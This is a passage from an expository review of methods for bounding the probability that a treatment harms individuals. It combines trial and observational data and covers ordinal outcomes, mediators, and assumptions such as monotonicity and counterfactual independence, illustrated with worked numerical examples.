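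A doctor can make a better decision by asking whether the patient wants the drug. For a patient who wants it, the average effect is 0.30 and the harm is at most 0.10, so treatment is justified for any λ below 3. For a patient who would rather avoid it, the average effect is 0.23 and the harm may be as high as 0.30, so treatment is sure to be justified only for λ below 0.78. At λ = 2, the survey data therefore settle the decision for the 70% of patients who want the drug, but not for the rest.

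Dawid and Senn had already tried the same trial with other observational shares: 20% treated and recovered, 50% treated and not recovered, 10% untreated and recovered, and 20% untreated and not recovered. P(H) then lies between 0 and 0.12, and they present this as a case where even the extra data don't determine its exact value. But Watson and Beckers point out that at λ = 2, the weight Dawid and Senn adopt, the agent only needs to know that P(H) is below 0.14, which the upper bound of 0.12 establishes.

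### Men and women with the same trial results

The best-known example of the method is Mueller and Pearl's hypothetical drug trial, the source of the 49% and 21% figures. The example gives separate trial results for men and women, then adds a market survey of 2,000 people of each sex after the drug's approval.

| Survivors | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, drug | 489 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 |
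| Trial, no drug | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
| Survey, took the drug | 378 of 1,400 | 980 of 1,400 |
| Survey, avoided the drug | 420 of 600 | 420 of 600 |

In the trial, men and women have nearly identical results. In the survey, 70% of each sex take the drug, and 70% of those who avoid it survive. Among those who take it, 70% of men survive but only 27% of women.

For men, the observational shares are a₁ = 0.49, a₀ = 0.21, d₁ = 0.21 and d₀ = 0.09, and r is 0.70. The lower bound on harm is r − p = 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21. The upper bound is the sum of q − d₁ = 0 for choosers and min(0.21, 0.30) = 0.21 for non-choosers. The bounds are equal, so P(H) is exactly 0.21 and P(B) is 0.49.

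For women, a₁ = 0.189, a₀ = 0.511, d₁ = 0.21 and d₀ = 0.09. Choosers again contribute nothing to the upper bound, and non-choosers contribute min(0.21, 1 − 0.489 − 0.511) = 0. The drug therefore harms none of the women and saves 27.9% of them.

The group recovery rates show what is going on:

| | Women on the drug | Women without it | Men on the drug | Men without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 27% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
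| Non-choosers | 100% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

All the men who avoid the drug would die if they took it, including the 70% who survive without it, while all the women who avoid it would survive if they took it. Treating all men is therefore better than treating none only if λ is below 1.33, but treating all women is better at any λ.

Mueller and Pearl add that 70% of men would survive if doctors could find a marker for the men whom the drug kills and withhold the drug from them. In their example, men's own choices already serve as that marker. In the survey, where people chose whether to take the drug, 70% of men survived, as many as any doctor could have saved. Only 39.9% of women in the survey survived, fewer than if all of them had taken the drug.

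The choice of which quantity to bound can change how an agent ranks groups. Mueller (2021), in *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data*, imagines a trial of a scarce vaccine. Among older people, 57% survive with it and 37% without, while among younger people the rates are 55% and 45%. These results put P(B) between 0.20 and 0.57 for the old and between 0.10 and 0.55 for the young. Observational data could narrow these ranges to 0.20–0.40 and 0.40–0.55, and Mueller concludes that the young should then come first. Subtracting each group's average effect from its P(B) gives the probability of harm, which is at most 0.20 for the old but at least 0.30 for the young. The vaccine would save more of the young only because it would also kill many more of them. An agent who cares about both benefit and harm should still put the old first, whatever the value of λ.

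Combining trial and observational data can also show whether a drug killed particular people without determining P(H) for the population. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. In a survey, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. The 28 non-users who died make up 1.4% of the 2,000 people surveyed, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. So, barring sampling error, no user would have died without the drug, which means it killed both users who died. The usual calculation uses only the trial and divides the 2 extra deaths by the 16, which gives a 12.5% probability that the drug caused the man's death. For the population, P(H) could still be anywhere between 0.002 and 0.016.

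### Whether average effects reveal the same harm

Mueller and Pearl argue that the male patients show why doctors need counterfactual reasoning. The drug raises men's survival by 28 percentage points on average, and the trial alone does not reveal that it kills 21% of them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, think the comparison is unfair because it uses the observational data in the counterfactual analysis but not in the ordinary one. An ordinary analysis that also took into account which treatment each man would choose for himself would find that the drug raises survival by 70 points among men who want it and lowers it by 70 points among men who do not.

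They prove that whenever the two studies can be merged properly, the lower bound on P(H) is above zero exactly when the average effect is negative among choosers or among non-choosers. This follows from the bounds above. The term q − r is the average loss among choosers multiplied by their share of the population, r − p is the same for non-choosers, and the lower bound adds up whichever of these is positive. In their earlier article, Sarvet and Stensrud show that observational data improve the lower bound exactly when those data also help a doctor who cares only about recoveries, since both happen when the treatment helps one group and hurts the other. For men, treating only those who want the drug raises survival from 49% to 70%.

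Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, use the same kind of data but do not mention harm. They use the average outcomes under "treat all", "treat none" and usual care to bound the proportion of consultations with physicians whose own decisions outperform the better of the two uniform policies. They assume that no physician does worse than the worse of the two.

This is a good answer to the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect the harm to men. It is incomplete for a harm-averse agent, who also needs to know how large the harm could be, because the theorem concerns only the lower bound. In the Watson and Beckers example, the drug helps both groups on average, so neither analysis detects any harm, and a doctor who maximises recoveries treats everyone. But P(H) may still be as high as 0.16, which leaves an agent with λ = 2 undecided. Whether the agent ought to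 care about that is a separate ethical question.

Dawid and Senn criticize the example's exact result. Natural choice, like any other covariate, gives an exact P(H) only if at least one of the two actions has a certain outcome in each group. This holds for the men because those who want the drug always die without it, and those who do not want it always die on it. A doctor who knows the patient's wish therefore has no trade-off to weigh. Sarvet and Stensrud, who describe the imaginary patients as "exceptionally adept" at avoiding certain death, add that whenever the data fix P(H) at an exact value above zero, either harm or benefit is impossible within each group.

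Data that give exact answers also only just pass the compatibility check. If one more woman or one fewer man had survived on the drug in the trial, the data would have failed it. Mueller and Pearl say that they chose 489 instead of 490 to get clean results, and that data will not generally give exact values.

Their case doesn't depend on exactness. They argue that trialists usually throw away observational data for fear of confounding, whereas these bounds don't require its absence, and confounding can even narrow them. They also argue that the bounds can direct research. Nobody would have looked for a difference between the sexes on the trial results alone, but with the combined data researchers know where to look for a mechanism or a marker. Their third point is that sorting trial patients by more characteristics leaves few people in each group, while observational studies tend to be large.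 The first two points hold despite the criticism, though Sarvet and Stensrud have shown that an analysis of average effects by natural choice would also flag the men. The third is only half right, because the bounds still depend on p and q, which come from the smaller trial.

### Conditions for merging the studies

We fill in the table by subtracting a number in one study from a number in the other. This is valid only if the two studies sampled the same population, the treatment was the same in both, and the observational study recorded each person's natural choice of treatment.

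The first condition is the hardest to meet. Trials have entry criteria, and participants must agree to random assignment. People with a strong aversion to a drug will presumably decline, and in the men's example these are the people it kills. If only 10% of the men in the trial had been non-choosers, instead of 30%, survival in the trial would have been 63% on the drug and 7% without it. The check would detect this, because 21% of the men in the survey survived without the drug. The check is less reliable in milder cases. If non-choosers made up 20% of the trial in the Watson and Beckers example, the data would pass the check, and the upper bound on P(H) would be 0.153 instead of 0.16.

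The error can be far larger for the lower bound. For men, the finding of harm comes entirely from the difference between 70% survival in the survey and 49% in the trial's drug arm. If the men in the survey were healthier than those in the trial, some or all of that 21-point difference would be an artefact. Trialists distrust comparisons between studies for this reason. Dawid and Senn already doubt that trial patients resemble the patients a doctor sees, and they find it even less plausible that two such different kinds of study contain similar people. Sakaguchi's version of the condition is somewhat easier to satisfy because it only requires the populations to match among people with the same recorded characteristics. It might hold, for instance, when economists combine an experiment on class sizes with records from the same school system.

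The second condition, which statisticians call consistency, is that a person who would choose the drug fares the same whether they choose it or a trialist assigns it. Mueller and Pearl assume that the response depends only on biology. They concede in a footnote that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations that affect how patients respond. Their calculations also assume that everyone in the trial took the treatment as assigned. Outside a trial, patients may skip doses or start later, so the survey may measure a different treatment.

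The third condition can fail in two ways. If the records are wrong, for example because they list prescriptions that patients never took, the shares a₁, a₀, d₁ and d₀ are wrong and so are the bounds. If the records are right but people could not get the treatment they wanted, the bounds still hold, because they only require the groups to reflect the treatment people would receive without intervention. But a doctor can no longer tell a patient's group by asking what the patient wants. Mueller's vaccine example has this problem, since many unvaccinated people would have liked the vaccine during a shortage.

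Using a patient's wish as a guide also requires the relation between wishes and the drug's effects to stay the same over time, which Sarvet and Stensrud list as a separate assumption. In Mueller and Pearl's story, some people avoided the drug because of side effects and rumours of unexpected deaths. If a newspaper reported that the drug kills one man in five, many more men would avoid it, and a man's reluctance would no longer mean that the drug would kill him.

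A doubly randomised preference trial removes most of these difficulties. Researchers assign people at random to the treatment, to the control, or to a third group whose members choose for themselves. The three groups therefore come from one population, and the same team records what each person takes. Sakaguchi applies the bounds to such a trial from the 2008 US presidential election, which tested how negative campaign advertisements affected people's opinions of the candidates. Including the self-selecting group substantially narrowed the range for the share of people whose opinion of a candidate the advertisements lowered, and strengthened the evidence that this share was sizeable. In these trials, the comparison between r and p is between randomised groups, though a patient may still respond differently outside the study.

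## Bounding harm when outcomes have more than two values or the causal diagram is partly known

The bounds so far treat recovery as binary. Many outcomes have more levels, such as death, survival with a disability and full recovery, and some, such as blood pressure, are continuous. An agent then has to consider the size of each person's loss as well as the number of people harmed.

A more general method covers all these cases. The analyst lists every pair of outcomes that a person could have under the action and the default, and treats the share of people with each pair as an unknown. Each rate in a trial is a sum of some of these unknowns, and harm is a weighted sum of them, so the analyst can use linear programming to find the smallest and largest harm that fit the data. Tian and Pearl derived their bounds for binary outcomes from a similar linear program. *Bounds and Identification of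 Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) proves that these bounds are sharp whether the constraints come from a trial, from observational data or from both.

### Three ordered outcomes

Suppose that 30% of patients die on a drug, 30% survive with a disability and 40% recover fully. Without the drug, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Let 0, 1 and 2 stand for death, disability and full recovery, and let hᵢⱼ be the share of people who would have outcome i on the drug and outcome j without it. For example, h₀₂ is the share who would die on the drug but recover fully without it.

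| | Death without the drug | Disability without it | Recovery without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death on the drug | h₀₀ | h₀₁ | h₀₂ | 0.3 |
| Disability on the drug | h₁₀ | h₁₁ | h₁₂ | 0.3 |
| Recovery on the drug | h₂₀ | h₂₁ | h₂₂ | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Each row and column gives one constraint, such as h₀₀ + h₀₁ + h₀₂ = 0.3, and no entry may be negative. One of the six constraints follows from the other five, which leaves four free numbers, where the binary table had one. With utilities of 0, ½ and 1, the program minimises and maximises

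P(H) = h₀₁ + h₀₂ + h₁₂

or

expected harm = ½h₀₁ + h₀₂ + ½h₁₂.

The probability of harm can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Here are three populations that would all produce these trial results:

| Population | Harmed | Helped | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same rank under both actions | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Those who die on the drug would have recovered fully | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
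| Those who die would have been disabled, and those left disabled would have recovered | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The last population has twice as many victims as the one above it, but each loses half as much. The drug raises expected utility by 0.1 in all three.

With binary outcomes, a trial at least identifies the share of people the action helps minus the share it harms, because this difference is the ATE. *Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes* (2019) shows that when the outcome has more than two levels, a trial gives only bounds on this difference. In the table, the difference takes the values 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2.

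Collapsing the scale to two values can also hide harm. A trialist who recorded only survival, or only full recovery, would conclude that the drug harms at most 30% of patients. For ordered outcomes with any number of levels, *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) solves the program analytically and gives the bounds as formulas in the trial's rates.

### How many people lose and how much they lose

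Expected harm is the sum of the harm at each outcome threshold. For example, a patient who dies on the drug but would have recovered fully without it misses two thresholds, survival and full recovery, each worth half a unit of utility. Whether a patient reaches a given threshold is a binary outcome, so the trial bounds on P(H) apply, with p and q as the shares of people who reach it. Weighting the bounds at each threshold by its utility and adding them up gives bounds on expected harm.

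These bounds are sharp because one population reaches the limit at every threshold at once. Pairing the outcomes in the same rank order gives the minimum, since the person who does best under the action would also do best under the default. Pairing them in reverse order gives the maximum, since that person would then do worst under the default. According to *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020), Fan and Park introduced the ordering that underlies these pairings into the study of treatment effects.

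The number of people harmed has different limits. Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, applied a theorem that G. D. Makarov had proved in the early 1980s about the sum of two random quantities whose separate distributions are known. A difference is a sum with one sign reversed, so the theorem also covers Y_1 − Y_0. It gives

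max over t of [P(Y_1 ≤ t) − P(Y_0 ≤ t)] ≤ P(H) ≤ 1 − max over t of [P(Y_0 ≤ t) − P(Y_1 < t)],

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The reasoning is the same head count as before. Anyone who ends up at or below t under the action but above t under the default has lost something, and such people make up at least P(Y_1 ≤ t) − P(Y_0 ≤ t) of the population. The upper limit comes from counting, in the same way, people who cannot have lost. With two outcomes the formula reduces to the binary trial bounds.

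Suppose an outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under both the default and the action, and the action raises the mean by 1. The action makes the outcome more likely to exceed any given threshold, so P(H) may be zero. The two cumulative distributions differ most halfway between the means, by 0.38, so P(H) can be as high as 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

Reverse-order pairing makes the individual effect Y_1 − Y_0 normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so the effect is negative for only 31% of people. A pairing that reaches 62% matches each rank in the bottom 62% under the action with the rank 38 percentage points higher under the default, and matches the top 38% under the action with the bottom 38% under the default, so that most people lose a little and a minority gain a great deal.

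| Pairing of outcomes | P(H) | Expected harm | Average loss of those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rank | 0 | 0 | none |
| Independent | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Reverse rank | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Ranks shifted by 38 points | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The pairing that harms the most people produces less total harm than independence does. A harm-averse agent in Richens and colleagues' sense needs the expected size of the harm. Since the mean gain is 1 and expected harm is at most 0.40, that agent can justify treating for any λ up to about 2.5. Replacing 0.40 with 0.62 would lower the limit to 1.6, but that would be a mistake, because 0.62 is a share of people and the gain is measured in utility.

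Makarov's bound also limits the share of people who lose more than a given amount. In this example, at most 32% of people can lose more than one unit. But *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) notes that no single pairing of treated and untreated outcomes reaches the bound for every size of loss, so adding the limits together overstates the maximum expected harm. Here it would give 0.79, twice the true maximum.

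*Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) describes Makarov's bounds as often too wide to be informative in practice. Covariates narrow the bounds, as they do with binary outcomes. If a covariate accounted for half the outcome variance under both actions, and the mean gain were 1 in every group, the upper bound on expected harm would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 and the upper bound on P(H) from 0.62 to 0.48.

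### Several treatments

Adding observational data means splitting each unknown by the treatment people would naturally choose. With two treatments and three outcomes this gives 18 unknowns, which a computer can handle easily. The number grows quickly with the number of treatments because each type of person has one outcome for every treatment. With n treatments and n outcomes there are nⁿ × n unknowns, which is 81 when n = 3 and 100 billion when n = 10.

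Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, replace the search with formulas. They bound the share of people with a given response pattern, meaning outcome 1 under treatment 1, outcome 2 under treatment 2, and so on up to treatment k. Let α_j be the trial's rate of outcome j under treatment j. In the observational data, let c_j be the share who took treatment j and β_j the share who took it and had outcome j. The share with the whole pattern is at least the largest of

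- 0,
- Σα_j − (k − 1),
- β_i + Σ(α_j + c_j − β_j) − (k − 1), for any treatment i, summing over the others,

and at most the smallest of

- any single α_j,
- Σβ_j plus the share who took none of the k treatments,
- Σ(α_j − β_j) / (m − 1), summing over any m ≥ 2 of the k treatments.

With two treatments and two outcomes these are the Tian–Pearl bounds.

One of their invented examples has 900 patients with high blood pressure in a trial of three treatments, and another 900 who chose their own treatment. The goal is to bound the share of patients who would have a good outcome on treatment 1, a poor one on treatment 2 and a moderate one on treatment 3. In the trial, 77% of patients on treatment 1 had a good outcome, 90% on treatment 2 had a poor one and 74% on treatment 3 had a moderate one. These rates alone put the share between 41% and 74%.

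Of the 900 patients who chose their treatment, 483 took treatment 3 and had a moderate outcome. If the trial rates hold for these 900, all but 8 of the 700 who did not take treatment 1 would have done well on it, and all but 17 of the 782 who did not take treatment 2 would have done badly on it. So at least 483 − 8 − 17 = 458 patients, or 50.9%, fit the pattern of a good outcome on treatment 1, a bad one on treatment 2 and a moderate one on treatment 3. At most 58.8% fit it, because only 529 had the outcome it requires on the treatment they took. An earlier set of formulas gave a lower bound of 42.8%, which was too low to show that most patients fit the pattern.

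Such gains are unusual. In 10,000 simulated cases with three treatments and three outcomes, the new formulas narrowed the range in about 17%, and the average width fell only from 0.169 to 0.166. In another example, Shu and colleagues estimate how many students who pass an exam without support would fail under intensive tutoring but pass under lighter support. The formula gives at least 0.0125 of all students, which is 0.034 of those who pass without support. The paper mistakenly prints 0.344, ten times too much, and Shu and colleagues conclude from it that the risk is significant.

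They had checked by computer that the bounds were sharp for three and four values, and conjectured that this held in general. Shu and Li (2026) later proved it for any number of values in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*. Their proof first reduces the program to 2ᵏ × n unknowns, because for a given pattern it matters only which of the k responses a person would show and which treatment the person took. For two treatments out of ten, that is 40 unknowns instead of 100 billion.

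Shu and Li construct a population that attains the upper bound. For the lower bound, they treat the problem as a flow through a network, in which people who would show one response have to fit somewhere among those who took other treatments. The unavoidable overlap is the minimum share of people with the whole pattern. A standard theorem about network flows gives this minimum as the largest of 2ᵏ candidates, and Shu and Li show that only k + 2 of these can matter.

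The formulas bound one response pattern at a time, but with three outcome levels the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of three patterns, h₀₁, h₀₂ and h₁₂. In the drug trial above, each could be as high as 0.3 on its own, but their sum cannot exceed 0.6. Adding the separate upper bounds gives 0.9, so an analyst who wants the sharp bound on harm still has to solve the program.

### A partly known causal diagram

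A causal diagram is a drawing with arrows from causes to their effects. Researchers rarely know the whole diagram, but they often know parts of it, such as that a drug cannot change a patient's family history, or that it works only by lowering blood sugar. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) adds such knowledge to the program as further constraints.

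The simplest kind uses characteristics that the treatment does not affect. The analyst splits each unknown by the characteristic and requires the pieces to match the data for each group. The characteristics need not come from the same table, so one study might report results by age and another by sex. Xie and Li tested this on 1,000 simulated populations with binary outcomes and six characteristics. Trial and observational data alone gave bounds with an average width of 0.397. Adding the most useful characteristic reduced the width to 0.325, and adding all six reduced it to 0.317.

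Mediators are variables through which a treatment acts. If a drug works only by changing blood sugar, it can harm only people whose blood sugar it changes. Sun, Shi and Zhao (2024), in *Bounding the probability of causality under ordinal outcomes*, give an example with three outcome levels. The mediator is present in 95% of treated people and 15% of untreated people, and the best outcome follows in 70% of people with it and 10% of people without it. Overall, 67% of treated and 19% of untreated people reach the best outcome. Based on these two rates alone, the treatment could prevent up to 19% of people from reaching the best outcome. Using the mediator reduces this upper bound to 12% but doesn't change the lower bound. The result requires that the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator, and that nothing confounds the effect of the treatment on the mediator or of the mediator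 on the outcome. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are uncommon in practice.

*General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2027) extends the closed-form bounds to outcomes with more than two values and to partly known causal diagrams. One invented study bounds the share of people who would have no diabetes with regular use of a drug, prediabetes with occasional use and diabetes with none. The upper bound is 55%, but taking family history into account lowers it to 3.3%, because in every family-history group one of the three responses occurs in only one person in thirty. In a separate invented study, knowing that the effect runs only through blood sugar lowers the upper bound from 51% to 15%. A mediator that carries only part of the effect almost never helps, having narrowed the bounds in 0.04% of simulated cases with three values and in none of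 20 million with four.

Mediators also make the computation harder, because independence constraints are equations between products of unknowns, which makes the program nonlinear. Xie and Li warn that a solver may then stop at a local optimum. If that optimum is below the true maximum, a harm-averse agent would underestimate the possible harm and judge the action safer than it is. In Xie and Li's simulations, adding a mediator to a model with one confounder narrowed the bounds only slightly, from a width of 0.242 to 0.231.

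### Harm along separate paths

A treatment may help people by one route and hurt them by another. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) split the probability of harm into direct and indirect harm. Direct harm occurs when the treatment would leave a person worse off even if the mediator, such as toxicity from a cancer drug, stayed at its untreated level. Indirect harm occurs when the change in the mediator makes a treated person worse off.

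The probabilities of direct and indirect harm need not add up to the probability of total harm. Suppose a drug's direct effect hurts half the population and helps the other half, and its effect through toxicity cancels the direct effect in everyone. The drug leaves nobody worse off, yet each path harms 50% of people. An agent that can only give or withhold the drug should therefore look at total harm. The harm through each path matters to someone who could change one of the paths, for example by treating the side effects.

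Each path compares two outcomes whose individual distributions are known but whose joint distribution is not, so Yan and colleagues apply Makarov's bounds within groups and average the bounds. They use data from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered low-income families housing vouchers by lottery. The outcome is adults' psychological distress, and the mediator is the poverty of the neighbourhoods they lived in. Earlier studies had found that the vouchers improved adults' mental health on average.

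| Path | Bounds on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Direct, not through neighbourhood poverty | 0.319–0.459 |
| Indirect, through neighbourhood poverty | 0.042–0.935 |
| Total | 0.337–0.482 |

After allowing for sampling error, Yan and colleagues conclude that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants by routes other than neighbourhood poverty. This conclusion assumes that nothing unrecorded affected both where people ended up living and how distressed they were, which the lottery cannot guarantee. The bounds on total harm do not need this assumption, but they are sensitive to the estimation method. A simpler estimator put total harm between 0.133 and 0.639.

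These figures also include any worsening on the distress scale, however slight. A third of adults may have ended up slightly worse off, or some of them may have ended up much worse off. A harm-averse agency would need bounds on expected harm to know how heavily to weigh this against the average gain.

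## Choosing assumptions that narrow or settle the answer

The 49% and 21% trial leaves P(H) between 0 and 0.21, and Watson and Beckers' survey only lowers the upper end to 0.16. Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about how one person's outcomes under the two actions are related. Researchers can test an assumption if some possible data would contradict it. If it fits every possible trial result, they have to defend it on medical or other grounds.

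Most of the figures below use those combined data, in which the drug raises recovery from 10% to 40% among choosers (70% of people) and from 47% to 70% among non-choosers. When people choose for themselves, the recovery rate r is 42%.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that the action never makes anyone worse off than the default. It sets h to zero in the two-by-two table, so P(H) = 0, P(B) equals the ATE, and an agent should treat whenever the ATE is positive, however large λ is. Researchers often adopt it for other purposes, such as estimating the probability that an exposure caused a disease. But it is circular for a harm-averse agent who wants to know how many people the drug harms, because it presupposes that the number is zero.

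Monotonicity does have a testable consequence. A person who chooses freely gets either Y_1 or Y_0. If Y_1 is never worse than Y_0, that person's outcome can be no better than Y_1 and no worse than Y_0. Averaging over people gives

q ≤ r ≤ p.

The men in Mueller and Pearl's drug trial fail this test, because their r of 0.70 is above their p of 0.49. The women pass, because their r of 0.399 lies between 0.21 and 0.489.

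In *Monotonicity*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) give an example in which r is too low instead. A company says its antidepressant's chemistry could not prolong depression. In a trial, 58% of patients recover with the drug and 47% without it. In an observational study, 60% of people choose the drug. Of those, 30% recover, compared with 50% of the rest, so r is 0.38. This is 0.09 below q, so the drug harms at least 9% of people if both studies sampled the same population. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a man who stayed depressed on the drug has a strong claim against the company. This seems too generous to him, because the data only narrow the share of people like him who would have recovered without the drug to between 21% and 64%.

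Passing the test is weak evidence for monotonicity. The Watson–Beckers data pass, since 0.21 ≤ 0.42 ≤ 0.49, yet the drug could still harm 16% of people. Confirming monotonicity would require the upper bound on P(H) to be exactly zero. Mueller and Pearl show that this requires an exact equality between observed rates, which no finite sample can establish. In their example of a drug that meets this condition, nobody who chose the drug would have recovered without it, and everyone who avoided it would have recovered on it.

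Mueller and Pearl give advertising for a new product as a case where monotonicity is self-evident, because people who have never heard of the product cannot buy it. In that case q = 0, so the trial bounds already give zero harm without the assumption. In medicine, some patients recover untreated and most drugs have side effects, so anyone who assumes monotonicity would have to explain why the drug could not make any of those patients worse.

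### Limits on harm and on the size of effects

A weaker assumption, which Mueller and Pearl call ε-limited harm, is that the action harms at most a share ε of people. In their example, 55% of patients recover with a drug and 46% without it, and observational data put P(H) between 0.2375 and 0.4375. Knowing that the drug's molecular mechanism could harm at most 24% of patients narrows the range to 0.2375–0.24. An ε below 0.2375 would contradict the data.

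Mueller and Pearl point out that ε has to come from knowledge outside the two studies. This limit justifies treatment on its own only if it is below ATE/λ, so an expert who supplies one that low has in effect decided to treat.

When an outcome has more than two levels, researchers can make assumptions about the size of gains and losses. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* groups many of these assumptions into one family, in which the researcher states what share of people have an effect within given limits. Each assumption adds a linear constraint to the program that computes the bounds. If the program has no solution, the assumptions conflict with the data, and the researcher must revise or drop them.

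Assuming a limit on how much a treatment can help someone can lower the upper bounds on harm more than assuming a limit on how much it can hurt them. In the trial with death, disability and full recovery as outcomes, P(H) could be as high as 0.6 and expected harm as high as 0.3. Assuming that nobody loses more than one level changes neither bound, because the population that reaches both already satisfies the assumption. Assuming that nobody gains more than one level, so that the drug never turns a death into a full recovery, lowers both bounds to 0.2. The trial fixes the average gain, so if individual gains are smaller, they can offset fewer losses. With both assumptions, P(H) is at most 0.2 and expected harm at most 0.1. A doctor may find it easier to judge how much a drug could help someone than how many people it hurts.

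### Counterfactual independence

Counterfactual independence is the assumption that a person's outcome under one action says nothing about their outcome under another. The probability of harm is then the product of two rates that a trial measures,

P(H) = q(1 − p),

which is 0.21 × 0.51 = 0.107 for the 49% and 21% trial. With this value an agent should treat for any λ below 2.6.

Richens and colleagues define counterfactual independence as a device for proving their theorems and do not recommend it for estimating harm. They prove that it is compatible with any set of outcome rates by building a causal model in which the outcome under each action depends only on that action's own noise variable, which is independent of the others. Since the noise variables can have any distribution, no trial result can refute the assumption.

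In their own example, independence gives both treatments a P(H) of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is right for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1, which is harmless. The assumption removes the difference between the treatments that their definition of harm was meant to capture. Similarly, if half of patients recover with or without an inert pill, independence implies that the pill harms a quarter of all patients.

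The answer also depends on the group in which the analyst assumes independence. In the Watson–Beckers data, independence among choosers and among non-choosers gives

0.7 × 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.47 × 0.30 = 0.084.

This is lower than 0.107 because non-choosers have higher recovery rates than choosers both with and without the drug. The figure falls when groups that do well under one action also do well under the other, and rises when they do badly under the other. Splitting the same trial into mild and severe cases, with the invented rates used earlier, gives 0.029, while splitting it by the genetic variant gives 0.141. An analyst who assumes independence must say which characteristics to hold fixed, and the choice can decide whether a doctor with λ = 2 should treat.

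Observational data can refute independence in the whole population. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's trial, P(H) is exactly 0.21, but it would be 0.107 if independence held in the whole population. Even without such data, the assumption is usually doubtful in medicine, because a patient strong enough to recover without a drug is often more likely to recover with it too.

### Outcomes that depend partly on chance

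Independence follows from the model in one setting. In Pearl's structural causal models, the noise stands for unrecorded causes, and anyone who knew them all could predict the outcome with certainty. Dawid has long argued that the world need not be deterministic. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid and shows that, even in simple cases, adding realistic variables may not make a model deterministic. But he agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals still have a meaning, and he defines that meaning for models in which some chance remains.

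Beckers requires that every variable stand for something real and that the model include every cause of the outcome. Suppose a patient's age, genes, diet and all other relevant causes give a 50% chance of recovery with the drug and a 40% chance without it. The patient takes the drug and does not recover. Because the model includes every cause, this failure was due to chance, and the probability that the patient would have recovered without the drug is still 40%. Before treatment, the probability that the drug would harm the patient was therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the model omitted a cause, the failure would be evidence about that cause, and so about how the patient would have fared without the drug.

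If, given all the causes, a person's chance of recovery is B under the action and C under the default, then P(H) is the average of C × (1 − B) over people. This explains why independence gave different answers for different groups. The figure of 0.084 would be right if people who make the same choice were all alike apart from chance, and 0.107 would be right if everyone were alike apart from chance. Beckers concedes that a complete set of causes may be very hard to find in practice. He expects his account to be most useful for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

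Adding chance to a causal model does not by itself narrow the bounds. Watson and Beckers prove that models with chance and models without it allow the same joint distributions of natural choice, Y_1 and Y_0, since a deterministic model is one in which every chance is 0 or 1. Models with chance do make it possible to make assumptions about B and C, which can be weaker than assumptions about individual outcomes. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, had already suggested that such models could offer a middle ground in the dispute over personalised decisions.

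Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, objects that Beckers's counterfactuals lose their predictive power. Barbero argues that a government relying on them would conclude that tossing a coin is a good way to settle relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg. The problem seems to come from Beckers's rule that an outcome stays as it was whenever its causes are unchanged, which makes a lucky result look reliable. This problem matters less for P(H), because an agent averages over outcomes that have not happened yet, and the predicted recovery rates remain p and q.

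### Stochastic monotonicity

Stochastic monotonicity is the assumption that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, so B ≥ C for every person. Unlike ordinary monotonicity, it allows some harm. For example, a patient with a 50% chance of recovery either way may fail to recover on the drug, and there is then a 50% chance that they would have recovered without it.

Watson and Beckers prove that the lower bound on P(H) is then zero and that the upper bound within a group is

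c(1 − b) / (c + 1 − b),

where b and c are the group's recovery rates with and without the drug. For choosers this is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.086, and for non-choosers it is 0.183. Weighting them by group size gives 0.115, compared with 0.16 without the assumption. The drug is then justified for λ up to 2.44, so a doctor with λ = 2 should treat everyone. Applied to the trial without the survey, the same formula gives 0.149, which is just too high.

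The assumption never lowers the upper bound by more than half. Watson and Beckers also derive a rule that needs only the trial data. Treatment is justified whenever the ATE is above λ/(λ + 4), which is one third when λ = 2.

Stochastic monotonicity has the same test as ordinary monotonicity, q ≤ r ≤ p. Data that pass the test are compatible with both a drug that harms nobody and one that harms 11.5% of people by chance. The men's data fail it, which refutes both assumptions. Whether stochastic monotonicity is credible depends on the kind of harm that doctors fear. Richens and colleagues' treatment 2 causes a fatal allergic reaction in some patients, which lowers those patients' chance of recovery, so the assumption excludes this harm.

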